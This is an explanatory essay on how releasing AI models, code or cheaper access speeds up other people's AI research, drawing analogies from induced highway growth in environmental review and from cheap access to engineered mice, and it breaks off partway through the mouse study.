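# How the Release of Cheaper or More Accessible Tools Speeds Up AI Research by Others

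## What it means for a release to speed up other people's research

Indirect acceleration is the extra or earlier research on AI capabilities that other people do because a developer has released something useful to them. A release is any step that makes an AI capability or research tool available to others or cheaper for them, such as publishing a paper or code, offering a model for download or through paid online access, or cutting a price. The released capability itself does not count as indirect acceleration. For example, Meta gave researchers its language model LLaMA in February 2023. If a university group then found a better training method six months sooner because it could experiment on LLaMA, those six months would be indirect acceleration.

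Whether a release sped up other people's research depends on what would have happened without it. A rival may have been about to publish something similar, or the university group may already have had another model it could use. Road planners face the same problem when they estimate how much new housing a highway caused.

How much a release speeds up other people's research matters to a long-running dispute about openness. In *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) warned that openness about source code, science and possibly capability could tighten competition around the arrival of advanced AI, leaving less room for safety methods that take time. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) lists faster science and more innovation among the benefits of models that anyone can download.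 Both arguments assume that releases change what other people do.

### What an AI research project pays for

A modern language model is a neural network, a large set of simple, connected computing units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, the developer runs examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. It costs a fraction of what pre-training does, and *Open Sourcing GPTs*, by the economist Mahyar Habibi (2025), gives 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a common dataset size. Computing power, or compute,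 means the chips and the calculations they perform.

Outsiders can use a finished model in two main ways. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests through an app or from their own software. Some developers also sell fine-tuning on those servers. With open weights, anyone may download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Kapoor and colleagues consider weights essential for several kinds of research, including work on how models function internally, and note that companies have made experiments harder to repeat by retiring hosted models. A researcher who wants to trace a model's bias back to its source also needs the training data, which developers of open-weight models don't usually publish.

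*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) uses modelling by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, to break down the cost of developing a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day). Hardware makes up roughly half to two-thirds, and research staff a further quarter to half. The training run that produces the finished model accounts for only a small part of compute spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated its share at 9.6 per cent for OpenAI in 2024. For Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public, they estimated 12.3 and 22.6 per cent. The rest went on trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas, and unreleased models. These are three data points with wide error bars, but *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) similarly found, from measured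 runs, that counting only final training runs would understate the environmental impact of developing the models about fivefold.

So a follower who learns which experiments worked can, in principle, skip the larger part of the bill.

In a typical project outside the big companies, a university group pays its staff, buys some compute for fine-tuning and tests, and needs a model to work on. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the group uses someone else's or chooses another subject.

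### Five ways a release acts

Releases lower or redirect these costs in at least five ways, and a single release may act in several of them at once. (Researchers who study diffusion, the spread of models, code and know-how between groups, sort the routes more finely.)

1. It saves a step. A group that downloads a model doesn't have to train one. The mathematical model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) represents this by setting the time needed to acquire a model to zero once its weights are open. Its baseline also sets the time needed to put the model to effective use to zero, which is generous, since people need chips and skill to run a large model. A published method saves steps too, because it tells followers which experiments they can leave out.

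2. It lets new groups in. Open weights allow less well-resourced groups to replicate, study and build on systems that they could never have trained. Much of what they do, such as adapting a model to a minority language or to legal drafting, applies existing capability. Only the part that advances capability counts as indirect acceleration.

3. It supplies training data. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and hosted access is enough to collect those outputs. The method can't by itself push past the best existing model, because it needs that model as a teacher. It does help followers catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) contains a rough guess that distillation saves them several-fold in compute, though probably not tenfold, on evidence that the essay itself describes as patchy.

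4. It shows that something works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile: after one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others realise that they can do it too and pour effort into reproducing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. A follower still has to work out the details and then run its own training, which may take another three months.

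5. It raises demand for rival products. A popular AI product shows investors and customers that a market exists, and some of their money goes to competitors. This lowers nobody's costs, but it changes where money flows and what rivals think they must do. Baidu had kept its models closed until the Chinese developer DeepSeek opened the weights of its R1 model. It then opened its own ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

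A release can also discourage research by others, because a firm that can download a good model for free has less reason to build one. In Habibi's theoretical model, both small and large firms may find it profitable to develop a new language model while the open ones are mediocre, but once a strong open model exists, only the larger firms are likely to do so. A release by a follower may also speed up the leader, since leading laboratories read the published papers of poorer ones and can copy their open models.

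### Pace, location and magnitude

"Speeding up research" conflates three things that a release can change separately: the pace of development (how soon it happens), its location (who does it and where), and its magnitude (how much of it there is in total).

Suppose a company's open model leads fifty university groups to switch from image recognition to language models. The location and subject of research have changed, but the total amount may be the same as before. This is displacement, in which activity moves from one place, group or subject to another without adding to the total. Now suppose a release leads two laboratories in March to a method that both would otherwise have found by September. The pace of research has changed, but the total amount has changed only if the laboratories use the spare six months for further work.

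The location of research can also shift at one level of the industry but not at another. Kapoor and colleagues think that open models may increase competition in some parts of the AI supply chain, but they don't expect them to reduce concentration in the markets for computing and specialised hardware. Many new groups may therefore take up AI research while still renting chips from the same few companies.

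### Capability with and without the release

One way to compare the worlds with and without the release is to draw a curve of capability over time for each. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* applies the same method to the whole future of humanity, and equates the value of an action with the area between the original curve and the altered one. For a release, the vertical gap between the curves is the extra capability at a given date, and the horizontal gap is how much sooner the same capability arrived. There are three patterns to distinguish.

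In a temporary lead, the curves separate at the release and meet again when a substitute arrives, meaning another tool that serves the same purpose. The length of the lead depends on how soon a substitute would have arrived without the release. Epoch AI's lag figures give a rough idea of this for hosted models. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open models about four months behind closed ones on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results since January 2026, and *Data Insights* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. But followers were already learning from earlier releases when these lags were measured. Substitutes might have taken longer without those releases, so the observed lag is a poor estimate of what the lag would have been without them.

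In a lasting shift, progress with the release follows the same curve as progress without it, but stays some months ahead. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* describes the standard version of this idea in economics, in which a burst of faster progress brings everything forward by a year and the benefit persists. A release could cause a lasting shift if the next round of work built on other researchers' early results, and each later round built on the one before it.

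Habibi distinguishes a faster growth rate, which widens the gap over time, from a one-off gain. If researchers merely swap an older open model for a better one, the level of the technology jumps once. If the better model also stimulates more research and development, the technology may grow faster from then on. The claim about growth is much stronger and needs evidence over a longer period, because a burst of activity in the months after a release would look the same under all three patterns.

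### An invented budget

Suppose a field spends $10 million a year on projects that cost $100,000 each, with $60,000 going toward obtaining a suitable model and $40,000 toward everything else. The field completes 100 projects a year. If a developer then releases a suitable model that costs $5,000 to obtain, each project costs $45,000, and the same budget pays for about 222 projects a year.

The release should be credited with extra projects only until an equally good model would have appeared without it. If another developer would have released one six months later, the field completes about 111 projects in those six months instead of 50, so the release caused about 61. After that, the field would have completed 222 projects a year even without the release, so the release does not add 122 projects every year.

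The figure of 61 extra projects may still be too high. If 20 of them come from people who set aside other AI research, the release added only 41 projects to AI research as a whole. The figure may also be too low. If cheap projects attract new funding of $2 million a year, the field completes 133 projects in the six months and the release caused 83 of them, provided that the new money didn't come out of another AI budget. All these figures assume that the field can find people to run more than twice as many projects. If trained researchers are scarce, the savings will go into larger experiments or go unspent.

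The example also shows that a temporary lead can have a lasting effect. Cheap access is an advantage for only six months, until the substitute arrives, but the finished projects remain. Without the release, the field would need about 3.3 months at the new rate to complete another 61 projects, so its running total stays 3.3 months behind. Its lag in capability may differ, depending on what the projects were. The lag in knowledge is close to zero if most of them duplicated each other, and it grows if their results make later projects cheaper or better.

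### Estimating the missing curve

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the release, so difference-in-differences estimates it from a group that the release did not affect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that language-model researchers posted an average of 10 code changes a week before a release and 16 after it, while programmers outside AI went from 20 to 22 over the same weeks.

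| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model researchers | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Programmers outside AI | 20 | 22 | +2 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +4 |

The programmers' extra 2 changes a week represent whatever raised everyone's activity, such as the end of a holiday season. Subtracting them from the researchers' increase gives an estimated effect of 4 changes a week. The estimate depends on whether we compare numbers of changes or percentages. The researchers' activity rose by 60 per cent and the programmers' by 10 per cent, which gives an effect of 50 per cent of the researchers' starting level, or 5 changes a week.

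Both calculations assume that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the release. That is doubtful in a fast-growing field. If the researchers' weekly total had been rising by 3 over each earlier period of the same length, and the programmers' by 2, then 1 of the 4 extra changes comes from the earlier trend. Habibi, who used the method on LLaMA, found a moderate trend of this kind before the release and checked whether accounting for it changed the result.

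A good comparison group is also hard to find. Other AI researchers are the most similar to language-model researchers, but a major language model affects them too. Habibi therefore chose contributors to software projects outside AI, who are less exposed to the release but also less similar in other ways. If the release also raises the comparison group's activity, the estimated effect is too low.

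Releases can also come so close together that their effects are hard to separate. OpenAI launched GPT-4 eighteen days after Meta announced LLaMA, so Habibi ran one check on only the first 17 days, a window too short to catch slow effects. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a study of how financial markets react to new models, has to allow for business days that more than one release may have affected.

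Even a clean estimate covers only activity during the study period. It can't show whether a substitute would have appeared in month six, and in the invented budget, whether the release had caused 61 projects or many more depended on that date. Evidence on substitutes has to come from elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* calls for recording release decisions and the available substitutes at the time, because it is hard to reconstruct afterwards what other developers were about to do.

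## Highways: how environmental review decides which growth a project caused

In autumn 1972, a contractor for California's highway department began work on a freeway interchange in farmland between Davis and Dixon, two cities on Interstate 80. It would connect the freeway to Kidwell Road, which Solano County had not yet built because so few people lived in the area. In 1969, federal officials had withdrawn an approval because there would be too little traffic without the road. The official purpose of the $519,000 interchange was to replace a dangerous opening in the freeway that a handful of local drivers used.

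Dixon and Solano County had larger plans for the land. A 1963 plan for the Dixon area set aside about 3,400 acres beside the freeway for future industry, and a county agency was promoting a 150-acre research park for companies that wanted to be near the University of California, Davis. Without the interchange, drivers going from the park to the campus would first have to go a mile and a half in the wrong direction to the next one, roughly doubling the distance.

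The city of Davis sued because it expected to house the park's employees and provide their services while Solano County collected the taxes, and because it worried about its falling water table. The highway agencies had issued a three-page declaration that the project would have no significant environmental effects. In it, the state's highway department said that the area was about to undergo rapid urban development because it was so close to the university, and that the interchange was therefore a mere convenience. But in court, the department argued that development was too uncertain to evaluate. The agencies also argued that the federal government did not have to study the development because private companies and local governments would build it.

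The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected all of this in *City of Davis v. Coleman* (1975). The judges noted that development could hardly be both inevitable and too uncertain to discuss. They thought it might become inevitable only if the interchange was built. Because the outcome was uncertain, they held, the agencies should have worked through several scenarios instead of skipping the study. The agencies also could not attribute the arrival of industry solely to private builders, because the only credible economic justification for the interchange was to open the land to industry.

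An AI developer that releases a model's weights can make the same arguments, claiming that the follow-on research would have happened anyway, that nobody could have predicted it, or that other people chose to do it. Highway planners and judges have spent fifty years working out when such arguments hold.

### What counts as an effect

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the law Davis relied on, requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The law governs only procedure, so an agency that has studied the harm may still go ahead. To prepare the statement, someone must decide which later events count as effects of the project. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office in charge of NEPA, adopted definitions in 1978, and its *Terminology and Index* (2010) reprints them.

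Direct effects are "caused by the action and occur at the same time and place", such as the loss of a wetland under a new road. Indirect effects are also caused by the action but come later or farther away, and are still reasonably foreseeable. The Council counted growth-inducing effects as indirect, along with changes in land use and population density. A cumulative impact is the combined effect of the project and other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, no matter who undertakes them. The Council noted that it can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions".

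An analyst finds indirect effects by following a project's consequences outward, and cumulative effects by starting with something that might be harmed, such as a marsh, and adding up everything that acts on it. A road that destroys two acres of a 40-acre marsh looks harmless by itself, but if nine other projects each destroy two acres, the ten together destroy half the marsh. The Council did not let an agency avoid a finding of significance by calling its action temporary or by dividing it into small parts.

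California has a similar statute with a looser test for growth. Under the section of the California Code of Regulations headed *Consideration and Discussion of Significant Environmental Impacts*, a report must discuss how a project could foster economic growth, population growth or new housing, directly or indirectly. This includes projects that only remove an obstacle to growth, such as the regulation's example of a sewage plant expansion that might let builders put up more houses in the area it serves. The agency does not have to show that the houses depended on the expansion, and it may not assume that growth is good, bad or unimportant.

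An AI release is more like expanding the sewage plant than building the interchange. The expansion removes a limit on building without being meant for a particular housing estate, and what happens next depends on whether that limit was the one holding builders back.

Neither definition explains how to measure growth. For that, planners use a narrower idea. *Assessing Indirect Effects and Cumulative Impacts under NEPA* (2016), a handbook from AASHTO, the association of American state highway officials, describes it as changes in the "location, magnitude, or pace of future development" that follow from changes in accessibility. A place becomes more accessible when people can reach it in less time or for less money. So the theory of induced growth is about how people respond when something takes less time or money.

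### Screening, forecasting and subtracting

The analysis begins with a rough screening, since most projects don't need a full study. A project that repairs an old bridge without adding lanes or access points attracts little or no growth. One that cuts travel times substantially, or opens a new way onto a freeway, may attract a lot. AASHTO also advises planners to look at the project's purpose, and they usually presume that a project will induce growth if its sponsors want economic development. Local conditions matter too, because an interchange in a fully built-up district has no empty land around it to develop.

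Planners can do all of this early. A screening process for the Montana Department of Transportation uses information about a project's features and location that is available near the start. But in *Growth-Induced Land Development Caused by Highway and Other Projects*, the legal scholar Mandelker (2013) reported that no agency in the decided court cases had screened its project in advance. The courts used criteria consistent with those in the planners' reports, but gave limited attention to causation and foreseeability.

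If a project passes the screen, planners must forecast what would happen without it, usually about 20 years ahead. They collect figures on population, jobs, house-building and farmland conversion, and project them forward as if the road would not be built. AASHTO acknowledges that this takes judgement and asks planners to write down their assumptions.

A county's land-use forecast may already account for a planned road, because the officials who wrote it knew the road was coming. If planners use that forecast to represent what would happen without the road, they will wrongly find that the road changes almost nothing. Measured lags between open and closed AI models are misleading in the same way, because they already reflect earlier releases.

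To forecast growth with the project, planners first estimate how much faster people will reach each area, using the same traffic models that engineers use to design the road. They then ask whether the time saved is enough to change anyone's plans, for example by bringing a rural district within commuting distance of a city. Next, they check for other obstacles to development, such as a lack of buyers, sewer connections or permission to build. AASHTO also suggests checking whether the local council has stuck to its zoning plans in the past or changed them whenever a developer asked.

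The growth caused by the project is the difference between the two forecasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that builders would put up 500 houses near a junction over 20 years without a new interchange and 900 with it. The interchange accounts for the extra 400. If 250 of those would otherwise have been built on the other side of the county, the interchange moved them, and only 150 are new to the county. The interchange might also cause most of the original 500 to be built in the first five years. That wouldn't change the 20-year total, but local schools would need places for the children sooner.

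Finally, planners estimate what the extra development might harm, such as a wetland or a water supply. This step is the weakest, because it depends on where the houses will go as well as how many there will be. The land around an interchange can usually hold far more houses than anybody will build, so even a forecast with the right number of houses can put them in the wrong place.

### Ways to forecast

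Planners have no standard method for these forecasts. The simplest method is to ask people who know the area. A panel of planners, estate agents, builders and local officials reads a description of the project and estimates what will happen with and without it, often in several rounds so that members can see one another's reasons and revise their estimates. Panels can consider facts that no dataset contains, such as a landowner's refusal to sell. But members may have a stake in the answer, and nobody can rerun a panel to check its estimates.

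Another method is to find a similar place that has already had a similar project. In 1981 the Council on Environmental Quality, answering agencies' questions about NEPA, told them they could learn about likely buyers from development trends "in that area or similar areas". This method relies on what people did, whereas a panel only predicts it. But its reliability depends on how closely the places match, and a town that grew after its interchange opened might have been growing already.

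A third approach borrows an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1 per cent change in another. If earlier research shows that traffic rises by 1 per cent for every 1 per cent of extra road, a planner can apply that ratio to the road a new project would add. This is quick and includes responses the planner might not have thought of, but it treats the project as an average one.

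Land-use models, the most elaborate option, are computer programs that divide a region into zones and simulate how households and firms choose among them as travel times, rents and zoning change. They can produce forecasts for every zone, but AASHTO warns that quantitative models are not necessarily more accurate than qualitative methods. For traffic, Caltrans' *Calculating Induced VMT from Highway Projects* (2020) explains that California's guidance permits estimating induced vehicle miles travelled (VMT) with either travel models or elasticities from peer-reviewed research. The expert panel behind that report drafted a checklist for judging whether a given travel model can detect induced travel. A model that holds the number of trips fixed, for instance, will predict that a wider road creates no new trips, even if it would in fact create them.

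### What Oregon found

In 1998, Oregon's transport department commissioned a study of how often highway projects change development. Researchers compared old and new aerial photographs of 20 Oregon cities over a 20-year period and examined six highway projects in detail, in Albany, Bend, Corvallis, Grants Pass, Island City and McMinnville. Moore and Sanchez (2001) reported in *A Guidebook for Evaluating the Indirect Land Use and Growth Impacts* that most increases in highway capacity do not lead to development dramatically different from local land-use plans, or from what would have happened without the highway.

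They didn't claim that roads never matter. Interstate 5 clearly changed the Willamette Valley, where new interchanges turned grass fields into sites for highway businesses. But by 2001 most urban land in Oregon already had a paved road, and a typical project improved a few miles of an existing highway without adding any access. Such a project removed a smaller obstacle to development than a road through an empty valley would.

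The finding is weaker than it looks because, as Moore and Sanchez acknowledge, local governments drew up their plans knowing where the roads were and where new ones were likely to go. If a plan allows a shopping centre at a junction because the state has promised to build the junction, the shopping centre will match the plan even though the highway caused it. A match with the plan is therefore poor evidence that the road had no effect. The guidebook deals with the problem by starting from present conditions and looking forward, which suits a planner assessing one project but leaves out the influence of earlier and expected roads on the plans. Oregon is also unusual in having firm statewide planning goals that local plans must follow, so a highway there may have been less able to change development than one in a state with weaker controls.

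### Where the law stops the chain

Courts need a rule for how far to trace a project's consequences. The obvious candidate is the but-for test, under which a project causes a result if the result would not have occurred without it. If a company would not build a shopping mall unless the state widened a nearby road, the widening is a but-for cause of the mall.

A but-for cause need not be sufficient. The mall also needs land, customers, finance and a sewer connection, and it would not exist if any one of these were missing. The test therefore identifies many causes but doesn't show how much of the mall to attribute to each. It also counts distant causes. The Kidwell Interchange would not exist without Interstate 80, and Davis, which objected to the interchange, might not exist without the railway.

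An effect must also be foreseeable to count. Under the standard that AASHTO takes from a 1992 decision of the First Circuit, another federal appeals court, it must be likely enough that a person of ordinary prudence would take it into account in reaching a decision. Agencies don't have to guess at the plans of unknown future owners, but they do have to make an informed judgement where trends or likely buyers are visible, as they were around Kidwell Road.

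The Supreme Court added a stricter requirement in *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004). The President had decided to let Mexican trucks operate throughout the United States, but Congress would not allow it until a federal agency had issued safety rules for them. The rules were therefore a but-for cause of the trucks' exhaust, and the exhaust was foreseeable. The justices unanimously held that the agency could still leave the exhaust out of its analysis. They ruled that NEPA requires a reasonably close causal relationship between an agency's action and the environmental effect, similar to the rule in accident law that limits liability to harms closely enough connected to the act. The agency had no power to keep out trucks that met the safety rules, so studying their exhaust could not have changed its decision.

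In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court went further. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, and an appeals court had faulted it for not fully studying the extra drilling at one end and refining at the other. All eight justices who heard the case sided with the board. The majority held that an agency need not examine the effects, even foreseeable ones, of other projects separate in time or place from the one it is reviewing. It also held that judges should defer heavily to the agency's choices about what to study. Three justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the board could not lawfully have rejected the railway because of harms from the oil.

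After *Seven County*, a city in Davis's position would have a harder case, because a research park is a separate project that other people build. The city might still win, because the Ninth Circuit relied heavily on the fact that the interchange was meant to serve the park, and the Supreme Court did not excuse agencies from studying the later or more distant effects of the project itself.

The 1978 definitions no longer have legal force. The Council dropped their language on indirect and cumulative effects in 2020 and restored it in 2022. After an order from President Trump, it removed all its NEPA regulations in April 2025 and confirmed the removal in January 2026. Federal agencies now follow the statute, court decisions and their own procedures. The statute itself has referred to reasonably foreseeable environmental effects since 2023, so foreseeability is still part of federal law. California's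 rule on growth is state law and doesn't depend on the federal one.

If the railway opens and oil companies drill more wells because of it, the railway caused the drilling in the ordinary sense, whatever the environmental review had to cover. Courts stop tracing effects early because they are deciding which studies an agency must carry out and which harms it could have prevented. A researcher who asks whether an AI release sped up other people's work has no reason to stop at the same point. The test in *Public Citizen* is still useful, though. The justices asked whether the agency could have changed the outcome by choosing differently. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, the answer depends on who else is about to release one.

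### What happened at Kidwell Road

The 1975 ruling stopped the interchange for years. According to the City of Davis's history *Growing Pains*, state officials had a new draft environmental report by 1984, and Davis challenged that too. In 1988 a federal judge ruled that the state still had not dealt properly with growth. The two sides settled the following year. Davis dropped its lawsuit, and the state promised at least $6 million for two other interchanges that the city wanted. Davis officials knew that the state could eventually write an adequate report and build the interchange anyway.

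Builders finished the Kidwell Road bridge in 1992, and 740 vehicles a day used it in 1998, according to BridgeLookup's data page *Kidwell Road over Interstate 80*. The Ninth Circuit had predicted, "If the interchange is built, development will occur." More than a decade after the bridge was finished, the director of a local land trust called Kidwell Road the last undeveloped interchange in Solano County.

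He made the remark while helping to keep the land around the interchange undeveloped. In UC Davis' *Agricultural Land to Be Preserved Along I-80 Corridor*, the university announced a $3.7 million package to protect 300 acres there through an easement, a legal agreement that permanently prevents development. Davis, Dixon, the university, the state and the federal government contributed. The California Aggie's *Purchase saves farmland from commercial use* describes another easement nearby, covering almost 488 acres. In January 2025, Solano County held a workshop on the development potential of eight interchanges, including Pedrick Road, the next one along, but not Kidwell.

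The interchange still had an effect. The land trust's director thought that an undeveloped interchange so close to two cities was creating substantial speculative pressure, and several governments spent millions of dollars to resist it. Some of the growth may have gone elsewhere, and some may never have come. The judges' forecast failed partly because people believed it and acted on it. Forecasts about AI releases can fail in the same way if a rival or a government changes course in response, so a failed forecast doesn't always mean the effect was weak.

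### Measuring the extra traffic

Development takes decades and depends on local politics. Traffic responds faster, and governments count it, so economists have measured it much better. In the standard study, *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), Duranton and Turner examined how the total distance people drive in American metropolitan areas changes with the number of lane-kilometres of road available. A kilometre of four-lane road is four lane-kilometres.

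Planners build roads where they expect traffic, so a city with many new lanes and many new drivers may have gained the lanes because officials expected the drivers. Duranton and Turner therefore looked for differences in road supply unrelated to recent demand. They used a 1947 plan for the interstate highways, a map of railway lines from 1898, and the routes of nineteenth-century expeditions. These help predict how much interstate a city has today, because engineers often followed old routes. The people who chose those routes could not have been responding to traffic in the 1980s and later. If cities on more of the old routes have more interstate and more driving, the extra roads probably caused the extra driving. The argument could still fail if the old routes affect modern driving in some other way, such as by making a city a trading centre.

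For interstates within metropolitan areas, 10 per cent more lane-kilometres led to about 10 per cent more driving, an elasticity of about one. If traffic grows in proportion to road space, each lane ends up as full as before. Duranton and Turner found suggestive evidence that the same holds for a broad class of major urban roads. They chose their name for the pattern as a tribute to the economist Anthony Downs, who proposed a law of highway congestion in 1962.

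The extra driving came from current residents who drove more, commercial traffic such as lorries, and people who moved to the city. Surprisingly little was displaced from other roads in the city, because few drivers switched from other types of road when it added lanes of one type. The study doesn't show how much of the new residents' driving moved with them from another city.

Later estimates are in the same range or higher. *If You Build It, They Will Drive* (Hymel 2019) estimated an elasticity between 0.89 and 1.06 for American states. *The Fundamental Law of Highway Congestion Revisited* (Hsu and Zhang 2014) found 1.24 to 1.34 for Japan's national expressways.

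These are averages over large networks, so applying them to a single project can give the wrong answer. Widening a road where traffic already flows freely saves drivers no time, so it gives them no reason to drive more. Tolls can also keep drivers away even when there is space. A road that brings more driving can still be worthwhile, because the new trips have value for the people who make them, and a city may want them even if its traffic is no faster.

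The traffic results are compatible with Oregon's finding that highways seldom change development much, because residents can fill a road by making more and longer trips from the same houses. Conclusions about induced effects depend heavily on what researchers count. Anyone who studies AI releases has to make a similar choice between counting activity, such as code changes or papers, and counting progress in capability.

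### New and displaced traffic

Suppose a city has 1,000 lane-kilometres of interstate, which carry 10 million vehicle-kilometres a day. It adds 50 lane-kilometres, or 5 per cent. With an elasticity of one, interstate traffic also rises by 5 per cent, to 10.5 million vehicle-kilometres a day. Each lane-kilometre still carries 10,000 vehicles a day, so trips are no faster than before.

The interstates carry an extra 500,000 vehicle-kilometres a day. How much of that did the new lanes create? Suppose surveys show that 200,000 come from residents who now drive more, 150,000 from lorries and other commercial vehicles, 100,000 from people who have moved to the city, and 50,000 from drivers who used to take other local roads. Suppose too that a third of the commercial traffic used to run through other cities, and that the new residents drove 80,000 vehicle-kilometres a day where they lived before.

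| Source of the extra traffic | On the interstates | New to the city | New to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents who drive more | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Commercial traffic | 150,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| New residents | 100,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Drivers from other local roads | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total vehicle-kilometres a day | 500,000 | 450,000 | 320,000 |

Each of the three totals is correct for a different purpose. An engineer designing the road surface needs 500,000, the city's air-quality office needs 450,000, and a national government with a carbon target needs 320,000. With each wider boundary, some of the new traffic counts as displaced traffic instead. Displacement can also reduce the total, for example if the new residents moved from a place where people drove farther.

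The figures so far assume that the city would never have added the lanes without this project. If it would have built the same lanes three years later, the project caused only three years of extra traffic, or about 350 million vehicle-kilometres nationally. An AI release needs the same correction when a substitute model would have come out later. Road planners can often look up when the lanes would otherwise have been built, because the later project will appear in the state's construction programme.

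### From roads to AI releases

Much of this method also applies to AI releases. Analysts can compare forecasts with and without the release, and separate its effects on the pace, location and magnitude of research. Research groups need chips, data and trained staff, much as house-builders need sewers and zoning. The screening questions also transfer fairly well. An update that adds no new abilities to an already open model resembles a bridge repair, while the first open model that can do something useful resembles an interchange in an empty valley. A developer that releases such a model to attract outside researchers has made clear what growth it expects.

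A study area is harder to draw for a released model than for a highway interchange. An interchange has a fixed place, and its effects fade with distance, so planners can draw a study area around it and look for displaced growth just outside. People can use a downloaded model anywhere. A release in one country may lead researchers in another to switch subjects, and the analyst has to search the whole field to find out what they dropped.

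AI research also has no equivalent of a county's land-use plan, which sets out years ahead what people may build on each piece of land. Such a plan may already reflect the road, but planners can at least read it and ask why. AI companies mostly keep their release plans secret and change them often. Local control over building was one of the main reasons Oregon's highways had so little effect, but no local authority decides who may do research with an open model once it is out. Highway planners also look 20 years ahead, whereas a forecast of AI research without a particular release may be out of date within months.

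The road elasticity should not be applied to AI research. Traffic grows until congestion cancels the time drivers would save, which is why the elasticity is so close to one. Researchers who download a model don't slow one another down. They may compete for chips and staff, which could limit how much research grows, but there is no reason to expect that limit to fall at the same point.

Years after the Kidwell Road bridge went up, local governments could still buy the development rights to the fields around it. An AI developer can likewise withdraw hosted access to a model after release, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so anyone who wants to limit what follows has to act on something else, such as the supply of chips.

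The but-for test also works badly when close substitutes exist. Suppose two developers open similar models in the same week, and a university group needs one of them for a project. If either model had not been released, the group would have used the other. Neither release is therefore a but-for cause, although the project would have been impossible without at least one of them. The same problem arises with a long series of open models. Environmental review handles such cases by analyzing cumulative effects. A cumulative analysis can show how much the releases did together, but it does not settle how much of the credit or blame belongs to each developer.

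The evidence is the hardest part to reproduce for AI. Duranton and Turner could compare American cities that had gained many lanes with cities that had gained few. A model that anyone can download affects nearly all AI researchers, so Habibi had to look outside AI for a comparison group. Economists can measure a research tool's effect better when it becomes cheap for some scientists before others, or in some subjects but not others.

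## Engineered mice and the Kinect sensor: research after a tool became cheap

In the late 1990s, academic biologists gained almost free use of two kinds of genetically engineered mouse that the chemical company DuPont had controlled through patents. Access to other engineered mice did not change. In November 2010, Microsoft began selling Kinect, a motion sensor for its games console, and within about a week a student had made it work with ordinary computers. Engineers could then buy a $150 device that did the work of cameras costing $10,000 to $20,000.

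Economists treat both events as natural experiments, even though nobody randomly assigned scientists to groups. Access changed suddenly, for reasons largely unrelated to any one scientist's plans, and the change mattered more for some lines of research than others.

### DuPont's licence

Biologists use mice to study cancer and other human diseases. For most of the twentieth century they bred spontaneous mutants, animals that happened to show the symptoms they wanted to study. From the 1980s, three new methods let them alter chosen genes. The knock-out method, developed at the University of Utah, deletes a gene. The Oncomouse method, developed at Harvard with some of DuPont's money, inserts a gene that makes the animal prone to cancer. Cre-lox, from DuPont's own laboratories, works like a cut-and-paste tool and can turn off a gene in a single tissue or organ.

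All three methods had broad patents, but Utah never enforced its own, and the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit mouse repository in Maine, supplied knock-out mice for roughly what it cost to breed them. DuPont, which had exclusive control of the other two, required researchers to get a licence. Those who signed had to report their progress to the company every year, could not freely pass mice to colleagues, and owed DuPont a share of the revenue from any commercial product from their work.

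Few universities signed. In 1992 the Jackson Laboratory's director announced that he would hand out Oncomice without a licence, in defiance of the patent, and some researchers took the legal risk of using them. Cre-lox mice were much harder to get. No repository stocked them, so a biologist had to ask a colleague who had made one, and the colleague often wanted to be named as a co-author. Making a new mouse from scratch took at least 18 months and might infringe the patent anyway.

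After years of complaints, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated two agreements with DuPont and the Jackson Laboratory, one covering Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and one covering Oncomice a year later. Researchers at non-profit institutions then needed only a one-page form and a simple licence for their institution. They paid no royalties, and DuPont gave up its claim on their later discoveries.

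### Counting papers, mouse by mouse

A biologist who creates a new strain of mouse describes it in a journal article, which later users of the strain customarily cite. Citations therefore give a rough count of the follow-on research that each mouse made possible. In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) collected 2,171 such articles from 1987 to 1998 and tracked 432,083 citations to them through 2006. The DuPont methods accounted for 130 of the mice (28 Cre-lox mice and 102 Oncomice). The comparison group was 1,895 knock-out mice and 146 spontaneous mutants.

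The economists applied difference-in-differences to these citations, controlling for the calendar year and how citations rise and fall as an article ages. Because papers take time to write and publish, they estimated the effect in the first two calendar years of each agreement separately.

Comparing open research tools with restricted ones could be misleading, because better tools may be more likely to become open. In this case, only the terms of access changed, so a Cre-lox strain described in 1996 was the same animal in 2001. Murray and colleagues also argue that few biologists can have postponed projects to wait for the agreements, because the timing and generous terms were a surprise.

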